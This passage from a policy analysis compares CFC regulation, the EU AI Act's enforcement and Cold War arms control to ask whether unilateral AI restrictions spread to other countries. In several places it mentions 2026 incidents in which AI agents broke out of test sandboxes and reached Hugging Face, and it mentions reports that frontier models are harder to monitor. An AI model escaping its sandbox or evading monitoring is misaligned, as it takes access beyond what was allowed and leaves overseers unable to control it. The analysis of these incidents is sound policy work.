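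The threat of further American rules mattered as well. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted, and the treaty was milder than what the EPA wanted. Inside the Reagan administration, the State Department warned that the EPA would have to regulate alone if there was no treaty. Senators introduced bills to restrict trade with countries that did not limit CFCs, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later agreed that the bills had helped him.

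The ban contributed to two of these causes. By shrinking the aerosol market, it helped make CFCs unprofitable, which gave DuPont a reason to want a new product. It also made the threat of further regulation credible, because the EPA had acted before and Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the agency act without scientific certainty. American companies that already faced strict rules, and expected stricter ones, wanted their European competitors to face the same rules.

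The ban therefore probably helped mainly by changing what Americans wanted. It did less to persuade European governments, which resisted large cuts until shortly before the treaty. The United States might also have gone on waiting without the ozone hole, which the ban could not have caused. *Going Forward by Looking Backwards on the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Longden, 2014) lists four conditions for the treaty's success: existing legislation in a leading country, a supportive industry, affordable substitutes and accepted science.

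Other countries responded faster to a later American step. The treaty's members had agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. President George H. W. Bush then announced, with DuPont's encouragement, that the United States would stop by the end of 1995, and in November 1992 the other members agreed to almost the same date. Following was much easier than in 1978 because they now had a treaty, worrying new measurements and substitutes on the market.

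### Why a unilateral cut can backfire

Economists have a general reason to doubt that other countries will follow. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, showed that a unilateral cut may lower the world's total emissions by less than the cut itself, and may even raise the total if countries then negotiate. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, also sets out the first of these results.

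Suppose two countries share a pollution problem. Each benefits from every cut but pays only for its own, and each further cut is worth less because less pollution is left. Suppose also that each country's best response is to cut half of what remains after subtracting the other's cut from 30 units. Both then cut 10 units. If one country cuts 16 to set an example, the other's best response is to cut only 7. The world total rises from 20 to 23, so the second country's smaller cut offsets half of the first country's extra 6 units, a leakage rate of 0.5 even though no company has moved.

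To see how a negotiation can make things worse, suppose instead that each unit cut by either country is worth 10 to each of them, and that cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Without a treaty, each country cuts 10 units, because cutting more would cost it more than the 10 it gains per unit. A proposed treaty would have both cut 20. The table shows what the second country gains if the first has promised nothing, and if the first has promised to cut 16 units whatever happens.

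| Situation | World's total cut | Second country's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, both cut 10 | 20 | 150 |
| Treaty, both cut 20 | 40 | 200 |
| No treaty, first country cuts 16 anyway | 26 | 210 |

The second country would have gained from signing, but the first country's promise makes it better off refusing. As a result, the world cuts 26 units rather than 40.

The result depends on the terms offered. If the first country offered to cut 22 units and the second 19, for a total of 41, both would be better off than without a treaty. A unilateral cut therefore does most harm when negotiators insist on equal sacrifices. In 1987 Donald Hodel, the American interior secretary, argued that every country should bear the same burden.

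Brandt replies to Hoel that a cut can also show other countries what cutting costs. If costs are uncertain but similar everywhere, a country that learns its own are low can prove it by cutting, and others can infer that their costs are low too. Something similar happened with aerosols, where American companies showed that cheaper propellants worked, but not with refrigerators, because the ban had provided no information about them. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it will probably be disappointed.

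The prospect of a treaty can also encourage countries to pollute more beforehand. The Protocol measured cuts from 1986 production, so a country that had restrained itself early would start from a lower baseline and have to cut further. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that strategic behaviour added about 200,000 tonnes to world production in the years just before the treaty, about a quarter of what the world made in 1974. They found that American producers became less aggressive over this period and foreign producers became more aggressive.

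### Whether the treaty itself mattered

If countries would have cut CFCs anyway, the treaty achieved less, and the ban's possible contribution to it matters less. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested this with data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments were managing CFCs separately. They found that production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, and then fell. They projected this pattern forward and concluded that without the treaty, production would have tripled over the next fifty years, because most people lived in countries below that income.

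Swanson and Mason's projection depends on this pattern, but Longden found no such relationship between income and CFC emissions after correcting for statistical bias and for how hard governments were trying to reduce emissions. The projection also assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1988, although the evidence against CFCs became much stronger soon afterwards.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion, finding that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, given what the others were doing. In an earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they reported that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the differences between countries.

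Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data were largely estimates, which showed bigger cuts than countries reported to the United Nations. He also thought the estimation method might have created the link between income and emissions cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that these were the figures available to governments at the time, so they were the right ones for studying governments' decisions.

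Wagner's criticism weakens the evidence for voluntary cuts, but the two conclusions can both be true. Rich countries might have made the first cuts without a treaty, because they had cheap alternatives to CFC aerosols. It is much less likely that every country would have given up CFC refrigerators for the same reason.

If Murdoch and Sandler are right, a country's example influences others only when it changes what they see as their own interest. A government that wants others to follow would then do better to show that a restriction costs little, or that the danger is real, than to show how much it is willing to sacrifice.

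### How far AI resembles CFCs

Aerosols were an unusually easy first target for CFC controls because the new propellants cost less and consumers barely noticed the change. The closest equivalent in AI is a ban on a practice that adds danger and earns little, such as testing agents with weakened safeguards on computers that can reach the internet. Other governments could copy such a ban at little economic cost. A halt to frontier training is more like giving up refrigeration in 1978. The cost of CFC controls was also spread over millions of products, while the cost of a halt would fall on a handful of companies.

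There is also no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, because no laboratory has an equally capable and much safer model that it could sell at a higher price once the dangerous kind was illegal. Outside testing would bring some business to auditors and might favour the most careful developers, but a limit on capability would cost every laboratory revenue. The AI industry is divided, as the chemical industry was, and Anthropic has proposed binding rules, much as DuPont broke with its trade association over environmental laws. However, DuPont changed its position on CFCs only when it expected to gain.

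Foreigners could also check the danger from CFCs more easily than they can check the danger from AI. CFCs stay in the air for a long time, and any government could measure them and the ozone without DuPont's permission. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face largely because the two companies published accounts. Because some Chinese commentators distrust American warnings, evidence that Chinese scientists could check would be more useful than another American statement. The difficulty of checking AI dangers from outside is an argument for starting with disclosure rules, but it also makes it harder to confirm that another country has followed a limit on training.

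The concentration of frontier AI development in the United States favours acting alone. The country produced about half of the world's CFC emissions when it acted in 1978, but it has developed every frontier AI model since 2023, so an American AI rule would cover more of the most dangerous activity than the aerosol ban did. A restriction on American AI might also slow Chinese laboratories, whereas the aerosol ban could not slow ICI and Atochem, which needed nothing from DuPont to keep making CFCs.

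When Americans gave up CFC sprays, they protected Australians as much as themselves, so they received only part of the benefit. But a rule that keeps AI agents inside their sandboxes benefits the country that adopts it even if no other country does the same.

The biggest difference between CFCs and frontier AI is military value, and it counts against acting alone. European producers gained sales while the United States held back, but they gained no power over it. If China used an American halt to pull ahead in cyberattacks, the United States could lose much more than a fifth of a market. The Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members made free riding on CFCs less attractive, but similar restrictions would do little to deter a rival that expected military superiority. This objection applies mainly to capability limits.

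Time is the other serious problem. Nine years passed between the aerosol ban and the treaty, and the European Community's partial cut took two years. Americans could wait because the ban cost them little each year. If a country halted frontier training in the hope that others would follow, they would have to do so within months, before its lead ran out. But a rule on testing or disclosure could stay in force for nine years while its supporters waited for other countries to copy it.

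## Whether EU rules become the practice of developers everywhere

A testing or disclosure rule can also spread without any other government copying it, because a company that sells in many countries may find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule worldwide and de jure when other governments copy the law. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had both effects, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022).

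In the formula for the net effect, F increases when other governments copy the rule. A de facto effect makes the leakage rate, L, negative, because dangerous activity abroad falls when foreign companies obey the rule. The EU depends on these effects more than the United States would, because a law that affected only European developers would reduce dangerous activity very little.

### What the EU asks for, and who agreed

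The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and of smaller models that the European Commission's AI Office designates as posing a systemic risk. These developers must evaluate and secure their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

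Companies that sign the Code promise to write a safety framework and to report on each model. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, compared with 15 in California. The Code sets no ceiling on capability. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides which risks are acceptable.

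Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

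Meta refused to sign any of the EU's code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (TechRepublic, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), so a signature is weak evidence that a company changed how it works.

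### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give access and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help it.

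The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The first real test of the EU rules concerns the summer's break-ins. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which relies on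 the Euronews account, says that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Several campaign groups have urged EU leaders to take stronger measures, up to fining companies and removing models from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check.

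EU politicians and officials disagree about whether the Act covers laboratory tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in the New Indian Express, gives both views. The EU can regulate the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in only if Regnier is right, and then perhaps only after the damage has begun.

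### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects a rule to spread when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rule is strict, the people or companies it targets cannot easily move, and making several versions of a product is costly.

The EU has about 450 million people. If the hypothetical developer that expects its next model to earn $60 billion in its first year made a fifth of that in Europe, it would pay $50 million for an audit to keep $12 billion of sales. Even the largest fine, $1.8 billion if $60 billion were its whole turnover, would cost it less than losing the European market.

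Regulatory capacity is probably the weakest condition. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The AFP report gives a total of about 125, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough. The office also needs access to the models. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

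A rule can spread only if it is stricter than what other countries already require. The AI Act is stricter than American state laws in some ways, since it covers smaller models and adds risks such as large-scale manipulation. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about 18 models were above the EU's threshold and three were above California's, though public estimates may miss models whose training companies keep secret. Illinois is stricter about outside audits, which its law will require and the Act itself does not.

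Rules on sales are hard to escape because customers, unlike factories, mostly stay where they are. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid it by relocating. Like other rules on sales, though, it has little effect on models that a laboratory uses only internally. Siegmann and Anderljung add that, for EU rules to spread, demand must not be too sensitive to price or quality. If compliance made a model so much worse that Europeans stopped buying it, its developer would lose less by leaving the EU market.

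### One training run, many releases

The fifth condition, the cost of making several versions, depends on whether a rule covers a model's training or its release. A developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so rules about training tend to affect the model sold in every country. But the developer can vary the release by country.

| What a rule asks for | Can a developer do it for Europe alone? |
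|---|---|
| Leave out works whose owners object to their use in training | Only by training another model |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | No, because customers elsewhere use the same weights |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Not really, because the results apply to every copy |
| Send incident reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| Label AI-generated content | Yes |
| Release a model later, or without some features | Yes |

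The first row has exceptions, because a developer could share the expensive early training between two models and then refine one differently for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung call such a split "early forking" when it changes a fundamental feature early in development, and they expect it to be costly because the company has to maintain both versions.

A release delay is much easier to confine to one region. In the hypothetical, a 30-day test before release costs the company $4.9 billion in sales if it waits everywhere and about $1 billion if it waits only in Europe. A European waiting period would therefore probably delay the model only in Europe.

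The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June had the worldwide effect that EU rules are supposed to have. But that order was based on users' nationality, which is harder to determine than their location. Companies can usually estimate what country a customer is in, so they can more easily limit the effect of EU rules to the EU.

### The 2022 forecast

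When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some systems that the Act calls "high-risk", such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. They were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, because the proposal did not yet set specific duties for them. But they reasoned that developers might want anything built on their models to meet EU requirements by default, and they foresaw that legislators might add duties for the models themselves.

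Legislators did add them. The stronger prediction, about high-risk systems, is still untested because the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

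Some evidence suggests that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the EU AI Act. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that the foundation called this a Brussels effect, but "not yet broad-based".

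The figure is a share of the companies that mention the Act, so it does not show how many companies mention it. A Japanese company that sells in Germany also has to comply there, and may mention the Act without changing anything it does in Japan. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence from impact.

The forecast about other governments copying EU rules has had mixed results. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, and Brazil's Senate passed a bill in 2024 that also sorts AI by risk. Both resemble the EU's approach to high-risk uses. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy the EU, but China was already writing its own rules. For frontier models, the closest matches to EU law are American state laws, and CSIS doubts that these came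 from Europe.

### Withheld releases and American pressure

Companies can also respond to EU rules by keeping products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple delayed several AI features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It brought the main features to European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Meta was then in a dispute with European privacy regulators about training on users' posts.

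Both cases show that large companies will treat Europe separately when a rule affects release, but neither is good evidence about the AI Act, because both happened before its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Europeans may have avoided some risks of those products, or may just have waited longer for them. Meta kept building the models either way.

The US government has also pushed back, accusing the Commission in August 2025 of forcing American companies to sign the Code. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, also under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. If the Commission expects retaliation for fining Google, it has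 reason to hesitate before fining AI developers such as OpenAI.

This is a weakness in applying Bradford's theory to AI, because her conditions describe how companies respond to a regulator and leave out what a foreign government might do to protect them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the public record consists mostly of questions.

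### Three explanations for similar practice

Leading developers now do much of what the Code calls for. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found a great deal of overlap between companies' published safety frameworks and the Code. EU law could have produced this overlap, but the EU may have written down what companies had already promised, or American state laws may have pushed them in the same direction.

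The timing suggests that companies have frameworks because of earlier promises rather than EU rules. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks and to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Meta published its framework in February 2025, five months before the Code came out, and then refused to sign the Code. Companies may have been anticipating EU law, but Meta's refusal makes that explanation less plausible in its case.

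The details of the state laws also suggest that they weren't copied from the EU. California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A law copied from the EU would probably have used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and included manipulation among the risks, but California's covers a narrower set of harms. CSIS reports that EU negotiators used the same order as a benchmark, so some of the influence went from the US to the EU. The two efforts also shared people, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported California's vetoed bill and then led the Code's work on reducing technical risks. CSIS calls the result "coevolution" and thinks the Brussels effect is an unlikely explanation.

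EU law has probably had more influence on what companies tell regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer formal questions from Brussels about tests they ran for their own purposes, which no voluntary commitment could have made them do. This affects American companies but does not yet change how they work outside Europe.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by looking for practices that only one of them predicts:

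- If companies test for large-scale manipulation even in models they do not sell in Europe, EU law is the likely cause, because the state laws do not cover that risk. The Seoul promises would be a rival explanation only for companies that tested for it before the Code.
- If a developer too small for California's $500 million revenue threshold adopts the Code's practices worldwide, state law is not the reason.
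- If Meta's safety practices stay as close to the Code as those of the companies that signed, signing made little difference.
- If a company files its detailed model reports only in Brussels, the rule has had a European effect and no more.

A compliance team writing its first model report under the Code can tailor it to Europe or make it usable by regulators elsewhere. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that the EU should make the second option the obvious one. This would be a modest but plausible form of the Brussels effect, because sending the same report to more regulators takes less work than writing another.

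### Why capability limits would spread less

Similar disclosure rules in the EU, California and New York do not make it likely that capability limits will converge too. Companies had already adopted much of what the disclosure rules require, so obeying them everywhere cost little. The more expensive provisions mostly failed in the American states, and EU legislators never seriously considered giving regulators a shutdown power. Agreement on the remaining rules is weak evidence of how companies or governments would respond to the provisions they rejected.

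The hypothetical developer would pay for an audit that covers every copy of its model to keep $12 billion of European sales. If the EU instead banned models above some level of capability, following the ban worldwide would cost the company $60 billion, while leaving Europe would cost $12 billion. It would sell the new model elsewhere and perhaps keep an older one on sale in Europe. The ban would limit what Europeans can buy, but laboratories in California and Beijing would carry on much as before.

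A limit could still influence development if Europe made up most of a company's sales, or if several large markets adopted the same limit. An equally strict US rule could have more effect than an EU one, because the United States has authority over the laboratories as well as over a large market.

European leaders do not seem to be counting on the AI Act to slow AI development. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has proposed talks with the main laboratories about the pace of development, and the Commission is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Both efforts need the consent of companies or governments that an EU law cannot compel.

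## What arms control shows about restraining first and building up first

The EU, the United States and China cannot legislate for one another, so Washington and Beijing each have to give the other a reason to agree to slow AI development. American and Soviet leaders faced the same problem with nuclear weapons for more than forty years. Some advisers wanted to restrain their own side first and invite the rival to respond, while others wanted to build up first and then trade part of the build-up away.

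### Osgood's procedure

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, made the case for restraint first in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, calling his method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. He saw that every hostile move in the Cold War provoked a similar one from the other side, and he thought peaceful moves could be reciprocated too. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he suggested that a unilateral initiative is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases.

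Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes the rules in Osgood's book. Together with the account by Matthew Bunn in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), they amount to this procedure:

1. A government chooses a step that is small and reversible enough not to endanger it, but large enough to convince its rival that something has changed.
2. It announces the step publicly before taking it, explains that the step belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some form.
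3. It takes the step, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
4. If the rival responds, the government takes a larger step. If not, it goes on offering small steps in different fields for a considerable time, and it can reverse any that turn out to be dangerous.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, had a stricter rule, that a step is genuine only if the government demands nothing in return. He also doubted that officials who had spent years in the Cold War would respond rationally, and pointed out that workers in weapons factories might fear for their jobs.

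Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that Osgood's revised 1980 rules had ten criteria and put much more emphasis on protecting a country whose rival did not respond. She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a country may match its rival's small steps but still cheat when it has more to gain.

### The bargaining chip

A bargaining chip is a capability that a government builds up partly to trade away in a negotiation. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) defends this method, drawing on his long experience as a Pentagon arms control official. He assumes that a nuclear power would rather win an arms race than accept a stalemate, so it will agree to limits only when it believes it cannot win.

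On this theory, a government that is falling behind starts to build the weapons it lacks while proposing equal limits for both sides. The rival then has to choose between the limits and a race it can no longer expect to win. If the rival accepts the limits, the government gives up some or all of the new weapons. Cooper compares this to wage negotiations, in which a union gets more when the economy is booming and workers are scarce.

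He therefore rejects a proposal that the United States should withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and then negotiate with Russia about the rest, because Russia would already have what it wanted. Hoel similarly found that a country that cuts pollution before negotiating can end up with a worse treaty.

Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, argues that a rival that feels weak can build more weapons instead of negotiating. She also doubts that a country can use a weapon to show firm commitment to a programme while being willing to give that weapon up. Scoville (1977), in *Meaningful Arms Control*, complained that calling a weapon a "bargaining chip" had become the most effective way to justify it, especially if its military value was questionable.

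Building up first is supposed to make a treaty more attractive to a rival. Suppose the rival values winning the arms race at 100, a stable balance at 40 and losing at 0. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 and it will refuse any treaty. If its opponent's build-up lowers that chance to 30%, racing is worth only 30 and a treaty looks better.

The rival may suspect that its opponent will break the treaty and win. If it puts the chance of that at one half, the treaty is worth 20 to it and it will keep racing. A build-up lowers the rival's chance of winning but can also destroy its trust. Restraint increases that trust but can make it easier for the rival to win.

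### Cases of restraint first

Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests is the best-known success of restraining first. On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline.

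On 25 July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Bunn adds that the United States and the Soviet Union made matching cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for nuclear weapons.

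Writers disagree about whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found a copy in Kennedy's papers, sent by a man in Ann Arbor, but that doesn't show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

A better reason to doubt that the halt caused the treaty is that Khrushchev was willing to negotiate before it. In the speech announcing the halt, Kennedy also said that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks on a test ban in Moscow. The halt probably helped the talks along. The United States gave up little by halting, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could go on testing underground. Each side could check on the other because foreign instruments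 could detect the radioactive debris from atmospheric tests.

The treaty allowed underground tests, and the superpowers later carried out hundreds. Scoville cites it as an agreement that became the basis for larger weapons programmes. The exchange of gestures had also stalled by autumn 1963. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed high public expectations, West German objections and the coming American election. He added that the Soviets had begun to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington had to match or look insincere.

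In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without requiring anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in April 1972 governments signed a convention banning the weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

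The convention had no inspections, so Soviet leaders risked little by breaking it. Some of them may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. Even so, the renunciation was not a bad decision for the United States, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and whose advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military use. Most other countries did give them up.

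Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to develop new warheads, and it argued that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and that nobody could verify a ban properly. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument about verification. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

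This halt to testing was easy to check and easy to reverse, but it failed because the Americans did not want a test ban. It may still have had some influence. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt, and a year later Congress imposed one on the United States, which by then had much less use for new warheads.

The fastest exchange came in autumn 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Both governments had reason to hurry, because hardliners had attempted a coup in Moscow in August and the Soviet Union was falling apart, with warheads in many of its republics. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, had also dissolved, so many of the American weapons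 no longer had a purpose.

The Carnegie Endowment (2000) published a complaint that the two governments had never agreed on standards or monitoring for these withdrawals. American officials said in 2006 that Russia had not kept all its promises, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*. Cooper estimates that Russia now has at least ten times as many short-range nuclear weapons as the United States. The exchange therefore removed many weapons within months, but nobody could say how many remained.

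### Cases of build-up first

Safeguard, an American system for shooting down Soviet missiles, is the usual example of a bargaining chip that worked. Nixon announced it in March 1969. In August a Senate amendment to stop it failed by 50 votes to 51, with the vice president voting against the amendment. In 1970 the administration argued that it needed Safeguard to trade in negotiations, and the Senate again let the programme continue. In May 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites, and two years later they reduced the limit to one. The United States soon closed its site because it was not worth the cost.

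Woolf thinks Soviet leaders may have wanted limits anyway, since missile defence was expensive and worked badly. They would also have known how little support Safeguard had in Congress, so they may not have valued it much as a bargaining chip. As she says, nobody can know what would have happened without Safeguard, but an earlier offer provides a rough comparison. In 1967 President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defences. The Soviets, who were then ahead on defences, refused. Five years later they accepted limits on defences, which supports Cooper's view. But by then they had also overtaken the United States in the number of long-range missiles, so Safeguard was not the only thing that had changed.

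*The bargaining chip theory*, an early-1980s Christian Science Monitor article, describes Safeguard as the only bargaining chip the United States had ever traded, and notes that Congress and the public strongly opposed it. This suggests that governments trade away weapons they were already half willing to drop, and keep the ones they value.

Multiple warheads fit this pattern. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that could each hit several targets. Kienenger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gambled on this technology to restore American superiority, and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were deploying multiple warheads too, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. The United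 States spent much of the next twenty years trying to negotiate those missiles away.

The strongest case for building up first is NATO's dual-track decision. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. On 12 December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy almost 600 American missiles that could reach Soviet territory, but not until 1983, so that the superpowers could first try to negotiate equal limits. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

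When the American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. In January 1985 they agreed to resume negotiations, and on 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

The American officials Cooper interviewed were sure that the deployments had been essential, though they were judging a policy they had worked on themselves. Woolf replies that the deployments at first drove the Soviets away from the talks, and that the treaty became possible because Gorbachev wanted to reform his country and spend less on weapons. The dates partly support both views. The Soviets agreed to new talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so his leadership can't explain their return. But they did not accept a complete ban until 1987, after he had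 made a series of concessions.

Woolf is more persuasive about the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons. US defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, but the talks made no progress while it was rising, and the treaty took nine years to negotiate. START II would have given the United States nearly everything it wanted from a Russia that was short of money, but it never took effect. Russia withdrew from it in 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

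| First move | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy stops atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Treaty signed in August 1963 | 8 weeks |
| Nixon gives up biological weapons, November 1969 | Convention signed in April 1972, then secretly broken | Over 2 years |
| Gorbachev stops all tests, August 1985 | United States does not respond, Soviet tests resume in February 1987 | None |
| Bush withdraws short-range weapons, September 1991 | Soviet withdrawals announced in October 1991 | 8 days |
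| Nixon announces Safeguard, March 1969 | ABM Treaty signed in May 1972 | Over 3 years |
| United States deploys multiple warheads, 1970 | Soviet Union deploys them too | About 5 years |
| NATO announces new missiles, December 1979 | INF Treaty signed in December 1987 | 8 years |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, and the governments in the fastest ones were already close to agreement. But how long the cases took matters for AI, because the American lead over China is probably less than a year. Even if a build-up works as well as its supporters believe, it might take longer than the lead lasts.

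### A compute cap

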